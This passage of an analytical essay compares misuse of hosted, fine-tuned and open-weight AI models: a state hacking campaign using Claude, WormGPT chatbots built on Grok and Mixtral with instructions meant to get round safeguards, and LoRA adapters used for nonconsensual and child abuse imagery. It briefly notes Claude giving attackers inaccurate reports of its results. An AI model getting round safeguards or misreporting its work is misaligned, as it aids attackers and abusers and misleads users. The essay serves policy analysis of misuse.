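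If the group had held the weights of an equally good model, it would have had no accounts for a host to close, and the victims would have had to detect the break-ins themselves. The group would have needed its own chips, but that is a small obstacle for a state. Fine-tuning access would probably have changed much less. The group might have met fewer refusals, but it would also have left a training file with the host.

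The group's choice of model is surprising, because government hackers have good reason to avoid a service run by a company in a rival country. Perhaps Claude was much better than anything the group could download, or the group didn't expect Anthropic to notice. The first reason is weaker now, because US government testers judged that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to a Claude model released five months after Anthropic discovered the campaign. A similar group could probably now do much of this work on its own machines.

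Other attackers have adopted the same method. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One criminal stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the host's account checks trace the activity to the honest customer who owns the key.

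### Chatbots sold as WormGPT

WormGPT, a chatbot that did not refuse requests, first went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, a site popular with criminals. It was built on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. Subscriptions generally cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000. On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs named the man behind it, and its makers shut it down the same day, citing the media attention.

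Other sellers have since reused the name WormGPT. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, written for the security company Cato Networks, Simonovich (2025) examined two of their chatbots. Customers reached both through the messaging app Telegram, where one seller's channel had about 7,500 members. Both chatbots wrote a phishing email and a password-stealing script when asked. Simonovich then got them to reveal their hidden instructions. One used Grok, xAI's closed model, through its API, with instructions meant to get round Grok's safeguards. The other was based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

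xAI could cut off all the Grok chatbot's customers at once by closing the seller's account. The seller could then open another account or switch to a different model, and the customers might not notice, because they only see a chat window.

The Mixtral chatbot's customers don't have the model's weights. They prompt the model through a criminal host, so they would probably lose the service if the police arrested the seller, even though nobody can recall the weights. Something similar happened in 2023, when publicity ended the original WormGPT even though anyone could still download GPT-J. Open weights mainly make such a service easier to rebuild, because the next seller doesn't need a developer's permission. Simonovich doesn't report that anyone shut down either of the newer chatbots.

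The kind of access the sellers had is less certain. Simonovich identified the models from what the chatbots revealed about themselves, which can be wrong, although the Mixtral chatbot also gave technical details that matched. Simonovich thinks its seller probably fine-tuned Mixtral, but doesn't establish this or say where the model was running, so the seller may have used a hosted copy without downloading the weights.

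Casper and colleagues cite this research as having identified open-weight models that people fine-tuned for malicious tasks. That overstates the findings, since one chatbot used a closed model and the other may not have been fine-tuned. The Grok version may be unusual, though, because CyberScoop's *Uncensored AI tool traced to Mistral, xAI Grok* reports that sellers usually assemble these chatbots from open-source models and other tools.

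### Altered image models

Misusers much more clearly depend on weights when they make fake sexual images. They usually start with an open-weight image model and train a LoRA adapter on photographs of a particular person. The model can then produce new pictures of that person, including sexual ones.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models of particular people labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also checked a sample of models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. The makers needed only a small set of photographs and an ordinary home computer.

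Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model. In December, 44% of the new Flux adapters in the sample depicted identifiable people. This suggests that a new release can add to misuse even when older models could already make such images, although uploads were growing before Flux.

People use the same method to make images of child sexual abuse. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for this. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024.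 On one hidden forum they found 202 altered models, some of which could depict real victims of past abuse.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that in May 2025 Civitai banned models that depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new legislation. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 of them. But users had saved copies, and according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". They also built a separate website for finding them. The ban probably deterred many casual users, but people who already had the files could keep using them offline.

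The Internet Watch Foundation describes a bill, still before the UK Parliament in March 2026, that would criminalize making, possessing or supplying a model designed to produce images of child sexual abuse.

If these people had only had fine-tuning access, the host could have seen the photographs in the training file and every image they asked for, but it might still have failed to act. Civitai also let users generate images on its website, using machines managed by the company OctoML. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML's executives had said some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML added a filter after 404 Media investigated.

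### Have criminals used commercial fine-tuning services?

None of these cases is a confirmed misuse of a commercial fine-tuning service, although researchers have repeatedly used such services to remove refusals in tests. The seller of the Mixtral chatbot might have used one. Some makers of image models might have too, since Hawkins and colleagues counted the models but didn't establish where people had trained them.

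The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that these services are safe. Anthropic's reports were unlikely to include one, because its customers could tune only an old, small model, and only through Amazon. OpenAI ran a large fine-tuning service of its own, so it is better placed to know of any cases. A host that discovers misuse may also close the account without publishing anything about it.

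Misusers may also have had little need for fine-tuning. Claude's refusals didn't stop GTG-1002. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal with only basic coding skills who had sold ransomware made with AI. If prompting already works, misusers have little reason to pay extra for fine-tuning and leave more evidence with the host. Fine-tuning could become more attractive if developers made refusals harder to bypass.

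### Why the number of cases is misleading

Companies that host models can search their customers' prompts for signs of misuse. When a fraud gang runs a model on its own computers, victims who receive a convincing email can't tell which model wrote it. Image files sometimes contain information about the model that made them, which can help investigators, but people can remove it.

The number of cases that reach the public depends on both how much misuse there is and how easy it is to find:

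*published cases = number of misusers × chance that someone finds and reports each one*

The number of published cases can't show whether prompting, fine-tuning access or weight access leads to more misuse, because nobody knows what share of each kind of misuse is detected. Suppose 100 misusers use hosted models and 400 run downloaded weights. If hosts find and report 30% of the first group, and investigators find and report 2% of the second, the public will hear about 30 hosted cases and eight local ones. Hosted misuse will look nearly four times as common as local misuse, although it is a quarter as common.

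Published cases aren't a fair sample of hosted misuse either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably left out many people Anthropic caught early. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru et al. acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

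Anthropic also publishes only some of the misuse it finds. In its September 2026 report, it notes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It can see only what people do with Claude. Other sources don't supply the missing data. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own analyses as evidence of real cyberattacks, and note that systematic data on AI-generated scams and non-consensual sexual images is still limited.

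The figures for image models have different problems. Researchers could count the models because people shared them openly, but nobody can count the images people made with them at home. One person may have downloaded hundreds of models, and one model can produce any number of images. The Internet Watch Foundation acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that the number of abuse images it finds also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Comparing Anthropic's 832 banned accounts with Civitai's 15 million downloads would therefore not show which kind of access is more dangerous.

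### Which misuse needs the strongest model?

A fake photograph only has to look convincing, and image models small enough to run on a home computer can already make one that does. A closed model might make a better picture, but its filters often block such requests. Many people also seem to want tools to make the images themselves. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* describes a study, not yet peer reviewed, of requests that Civitai users posted for others to fulfil. Of the requests for deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), 86% involved LoRA adapters.

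Scam emails may not need a strong model either. The original WormGPT attracted buyers with a small model that was two years old, though that doesn't show that its emails fooled anyone.

Breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can waste hours. Even Claude sometimes reported to GTG-1002 that it had obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete the attack about 36% of the time, compared with about 4% for a model that gets each step right 85% of the time. Hackers therefore have a good reason to use the best model available, even if its host might catch them.

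A developer can make hackers depend on a host by keeping a leading language model's weights private, but only until open-weight models catch up. Keeping new image models private would do much less to prevent fake sexual images, because people already have models that can make them.
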